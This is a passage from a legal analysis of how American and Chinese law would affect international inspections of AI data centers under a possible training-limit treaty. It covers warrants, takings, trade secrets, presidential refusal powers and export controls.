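Routine visits are harder to copy. A three-month training run could begin and end between yearly inspections. The ongoing access in the draft treaty would avoid this problem, but an administrative warrant under the 1998 Act must state when the inspection starts and ends. A judge might well approve a three-day visit to a data center chosen for its number of chips, but approving inspectors who stay for years would go far beyond the housing and workplace inspections for which the Supreme Court designed these warrants.

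Congress could keep requiring a criminal warrant for inspections based on suspicion, but it would first have to make exceeding the training limit a crime. Otherwise a judge could not find probable cause, however good the evidence. A whistleblower's account combined with the building's electricity use might be enough for a warrant, but an anonymous tip from a rival government probably would not be.

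### What inspectors may see

The 1998 Act keeps inspectors away from research data unless the treaty requires access to it. At an AI developer, almost everything an inspector would want to check is research data, including the code and training records. Copying this exclusion would either prevent the inspection or, if the treaty required access to the data, leave companies with little protection. A better statute would name what no inspector may view or copy, such as model weights, and let only a secure computer process it.

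The Act also exempts people entering and leaving a plant, along with their personal cars. This makes sense for chemicals that matter by the ton, but an AI law would need to require checks for storage drives at the door. The company's guards could search staff on camera, which would spare employees a search by foreign officials, but the guards would be little use if the company itself was cheating.

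Another weakness is that the Act lets the government pass what it learns from a chemical inspection to other federal agencies to enforce "any other law", even though environmental and workplace safety officials cannot join the inspection itself. An AI developer could fear that a treaty visit would supply evidence for an antitrust case. Congress could ban such uses, with an exception for serious crimes.

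The fine would also need to be larger than the 1998 Act's $25,000, which Anthropic takes in about every 12 seconds at the rate of its third-quarter revenue in 2026. The Act's other penalties would have more effect on a company this size. A manager who knowingly blocks an authorized inspection can go to prison for up to a year, and a federal court can order the company to comply.

### Is AI a closely regulated industry?

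Congress might want to avoid warrants by using the exception for closely regulated industries. The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made that more difficult. The case concerned a city ordinance that required hotel owners to show police their guest registers on demand. An owner who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck down this requirement because owners had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing punishment.

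The city argued that hotels were closely regulated. The Court answered that it had recognized only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Citing a brief from Google, it added that if ordinary licensing and tax rules were enough, it would be hard to imagine a business that did not qualify. Rory Little, a law professor, wrote in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* that the decision appeared to restrict the older doctrine.

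Supporters of inspections could argue that AI belongs on the list because of its dangers. The Court said that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare", and contrasted hotels with mines. Two developers announced in December 2026 that models can find flaws in the internet's encryption. Such models arguably pose a greater risk than junkyards, which are on the list.

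But the Court looks for a history of government oversight as well as danger, and the state laws on frontier AI are very new. They mostly require developers to publish documents and report incidents, which gives a company no reason to expect officials in its data center. As of December 2026, AI is probably not a closely regulated industry.

A federal licensing system could change that. The Court would still ask whether inspections without a warrant were necessary, and whether they were regular enough to limit officials' discretion. It has upheld a mining law that required at least four inspections a year. Constant monitoring of every large data center would meet the regularity requirement more easily than rare visits. Necessity would be harder to show, because the Court has pointed out that officials can get a warrant without telling the owner and still arrive by surprise.

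An AI law would therefore be safer if it required warrants. In *Patel*, the Court suggested that police who suspect tampering may guard a hotel's register until a hearing. An AI law could similarly let officials seal a server room while a judge considered the case. A hotel can keep taking guests while an officer guards its register, but a sealed data center may lose millions of dollars a day, so the law should limit the seal to perhaps a day or two.

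### When access counts as a taking

A warrant answers the Fourth Amendment objection, but a company could still claim payment for a taking under the Fifth Amendment. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) held that a California rule letting union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was itself a taking, even though nobody had occupied the land permanently.

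Under the decision, an inspection can avoid being a taking in three ways. An isolated entry without a granted right of access is at most a trespass. A government search that complies with the Fourth Amendment and state law is not a taking, because owners never had a right to keep out an official making a reasonable search. And the government may require access as a condition of a permit or license, if the condition is closely related to the license and roughly proportionate to the activity's effects. The Court gave inspections of drug factories and nuclear material as examples.

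Suppose an AI law provides for two things at a data center in Ohio.

- American officials bring foreign inspectors in for three days with a warrant. This is probably a lawful search, so the government owes nothing for the entry itself. The company could argue that the old privilege belonged to American officials and not to their foreign guests, a question the Court did not address.
- Inspectors live on the site all year and attach their own recorders to its network cables. This looks much more like a taking. The opinion cites an earlier case, *Loretto*, in which a cable half an inch thick and two small boxes on a landlord's roof were enough.

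Congress could try to avoid the second problem by requiring a license for large training runs and making consent to monitoring a condition of the license. Developers would reply that the government cannot demand monitoring in exchange for permission to run computers in their own buildings, since the Court has held that "basic and familiar uses of property" are not a special benefit. The government would answer that training a model large enough to be dangerous is not a basic or familiar use.

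Legal commentators disagree about how broadly the decision applies. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer warned that it threatened many ordinary forms of regulation. A blog post from Lewis & Clark Law School notes that the majority said only that health and safety inspections will "generally" not be takings. The Regulatory Review's *Applying the Takings Clause to Regulatory Access* (2021) predicts that the decision will have limited impact. Benjamin Sachs, a Harvard law professor, argues in *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery* (2022) that the Court's exceptions also cover access that averts a risk to the public. On that reading, the government has a good case for monitoring the largest training runs, where the risk is greatest, and a weaker one for monitoring a university that owns 17 chips.

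Even if the company won, the government could keep the inspectors there by paying compensation. The Court said that the length of an intrusion affects only the amount owed. Rent for an office and some space beside the cables would be low. The company might also seek compensation for customers it said had left because of the foreign inspectors, and that could cost the government far more.

### Trade secrets and *Monsanto*

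Besides the problem of entry, the inspectors might learn something valuable. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data so that it could sell pesticides, and objected when the agency wanted to disclose the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

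The result depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each piece of data.

- Before October 22, 1972, the law made no express promise of secrecy, so disclosure was not a taking.
- From then until September 30, 1978, the law explicitly protected trade secrets. Disclosing these data could be a taking, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation.
- From October 1, 1978, the law told companies how the agency could use and disclose their data. Monsanto knew the terms and submitted data anyway, so it had no claim.

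An AI law passed in July 2027 would therefore be easier to defend for a model that a company trained that October than for one it had finished in March. Even for the earlier model, the government could cite Monsanto's loss over its oldest data, where the Court reasoned that a heavily regulated industry should have expected disclosure. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor was "frankly puzzled" by this, since the industry was just as regulated during the years for which the Court did find a protected expectation. The reasoning also fits AI developers poorly, because almost nobody regulated them until recently.

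A sealed check in which a computer reports only "match" or "no match" might not be a taking of property, because a trade secret's value lies in keeping it from others, and the secret would stay with the developer. A leak could be a taking, and if Congress had promised confidentiality to reassure developers, breaking that promise would strengthen their claims.

The 1998 Act protects a company's confidential information, but the government must disclose it if it decides that disclosure is in the national interest. It must normally give the company 30 days' notice first, and hold a hearing if the company objects. Under *Monsanto*, a developer that knew about such a term might have trouble claiming compensation. An AI version of the Act should at least exempt model weights and training methods from such disclosure.

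The first court case about trade secrets and AI transparency is already under way. California requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, sued on December 29, 2025, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge found that xAI was unlikely to win its takings claim as written. The ruling, quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), accepted that details about datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's description of them too general. The company asked an appeals court to reverse the decision on November 18, and no ruling had appeared ten days later, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

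The case offers little guidance on weights, which are much more valuable and the California law does not cover. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without suing. He also notes that the law covers models released before it passed, which could help xAI. An inspection law that applied only to new training would avoid that argument.

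### Who pays for a stolen model

An AI law could keep the 1998 Act's rule that the US government compensates companies for leaks, but leaks would be harder to prove. If a chemical process that nobody else has discovered in 20 years appears abroad soon after an inspection, a leak is a likely explanation. AI developers often reach similar results within months of each other, so a new Chinese model would not prove that anyone had stolen an American one.

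Stolen weights would be easier to identify if they were found, because they would match the company's own copy. But a foreign government could use them in secret, and the company could then neither measure nor prove its loss.

The Act also lets an American company sue a foreign firm that uses property stolen from the company. A chemical company might recover something from a competitor with American customers. A developer that lost billions of dollars to theft by a Chinese intelligence agency would have to rely on the US Treasury for compensation, and Congress might insist on a cap. The cap would not bind a court that found a taking, since the Constitution requires just compensation.

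### What *Bond* leaves of the treaty power

Congress needs some constitutional power to pass an inspection law. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty with Britain, even though lower courts had struck down a similar law that had no treaty behind it. On a broad reading, a valid treaty can let Congress regulate things it otherwise could not.

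A case arising from the chemical treaty nearly overturned that rule. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, spread irritating chemicals on a friend's car, mailbox and doorknob after learning that her husband had made the friend pregnant. The friend burned her thumb, and federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon under the criminal part of the 1998 Act. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices agreed that she should not have been convicted under the Act.

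In *Bond v. United States*, six justices avoided the constitutional question. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress had not said clearly enough that it meant the Act to reach a local crime like Bond's. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the Act plainly covered what Bond had done and was unconstitutional to that extent, because a treaty cannot enlarge Congress's powers. *Missouri v. Holland* is still the law, but a later Court could limit it.

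An AI law would probably survive even then. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, and a company that trains a model in Texas on chips from Taiwan and sells it in every state is clearly engaged in commerce. Congress could also use this power if the United States and China reached an informal understanding instead of a treaty. The lesson of *Bond* is mostly about drafting. If Congress wanted the law to cover a student who trains a small model at home, it would have to say so explicitly, and it would be wiser to leave the student out.

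### When the President may refuse

If an AI law copied the President's power to refuse chemical inspections on security grounds, a president could use it to exempt the most important sites.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name any algorithms. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods.

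Suppose that a week later, Chinese inspectors asked to visit the data center where one of these models runs. Almost any president would refuse. Measures that protect the model's weights would not fully protect the discovery. Slowing a data center's outgoing traffic can stop someone from copying terabytes of weights, but a method for breaking a code might fit on a few pages.

Developers that train the largest models are also the most likely to make such discoveries. If the United States declared 40 data centers and the President excluded six, inspectors could visit 85 percent of the sites. But if those six held half the country's AI chips, inspectors would learn nothing about half its capacity to train models. China could exclude its own largest sites on the same grounds.

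Congress could limit the damage by following the nuclear Additional Protocol, which excludes sensitive activities instead of whole sites and allows managed access. Inspectors could, for example, count chips in a hallway without learning anything about a flaw in encryption. The law could let the President refuse checks that involve a model or its code, but require a substitute, such as readings of power use. Each refusal could expire after 60 days unless the President renewed it in writing.

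Presidents would resist these limits, and reasonably so, because officials might not know in advance which harmless-looking detail would help a foreign intelligence agency. A court would be reluctant to overrule a president on such a question, so the practical check would be the other government's threat to close its own sites to inspectors.

### Export controls on what inspectors see

Under the Commerce Department's export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, such as an inspector, can count as exporting it to that person's country. This is called a deemed export, and looking at equipment is enough if it reveals the technology.

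A Chinese inspector would probably learn no controlled technology from reading serial numbers on sealed servers, but might from studying how the company had connected 100,000 chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list, but that May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Weights for a military system could still fall under separate rules on arms exports.

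Congress could solve this by authorizing inspectors to see only what the treaty requires. The exemption should protect the company as well as the inspector, because otherwise an engineer could break the law by answering an escort's question in front of an inspector.

The same rules could obstruct American inspectors in China. To repeat part of a training run, they might need to bring a computer with advanced AI chips, and the United States restricts the export of some of these chips to China. The US government would have to license its own inspectors' equipment, and would want some assurance that the chips would be returned.

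### Powers the government already has

No federal law appears to give foreign inspectors a right to enter an AI company. The Defense Production Act comes closest, because it lets the President demand information and inspect a company's records and premises. In October 2023, President Biden used the Act to require reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

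These inspections must serve the administration or enforcement of the Act. American officials could perhaps use the Act to find out how many chips a developer has, as part of a study of the defense industry. Bringing Chinese inspectors along to check a training limit would serve a different purpose, so a developer would have a strong case for refusing them.

State laws offer even less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but, as Sokhansanj notes, lets them remove trade secrets first. New York's RAISE Act covers safety plans and incident reports, and the Illinois law adds independent audits. A foreign inspector could read what the companies publish, like anyone else. States also cannot make treaties, so California could not make its own agreement to let Chinese inspectors into Silicon Valley.

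### What Chinese law would have to allow

The United States would want the same access in China, but several Chinese laws could make it a crime or a violation to show an American inspector what the treaty covered. Warrants are unlikely to be the obstacle there.

- The Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether treaty inspectors would count as such a body. The law does let officials handle foreign requests under treaties, so an agreement could supply the approval.
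- The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security and interests. An American who wrote down the serial numbers of chips could fall within such broad terms, so inspectors would need immunity.
- The Export Control Law of 2020 treats giving controlled items to foreign people or organizations as a form of export, much like the American rule on deemed exports.

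In October 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt.

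As a result, an American inspector could test a Chinese model through its public interface without an export license, but might need one to see how a data center connects its chips. The test would show what the model can do, but only the visit could help show how much computing went into training it. The final rules would therefore need an exception for treaty inspections. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). A short-notice visit could leave no time for that.

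The Chinese government could remove all these obstacles, but American inspectors could not appeal to an independent court if a local official kept them out. Their best protection would be reciprocity, as it was at Votkinsk. Congress could suspend inspections of American companies whenever China denied equivalent access.

It would have to define "equivalent" carefully. If an American judge rejected a warrant for a data center in Texas, China would see only that its inspectors had not got in. The agreement would need something like the chemical treaty's allowance for constitutional rights, and a duty to offer another way to answer the inspectors' question. Otherwise China could respond to one judge's decision by closing one of its own data centers to American inspectors, and the United States would have grounds to suspend the inspections altogether.
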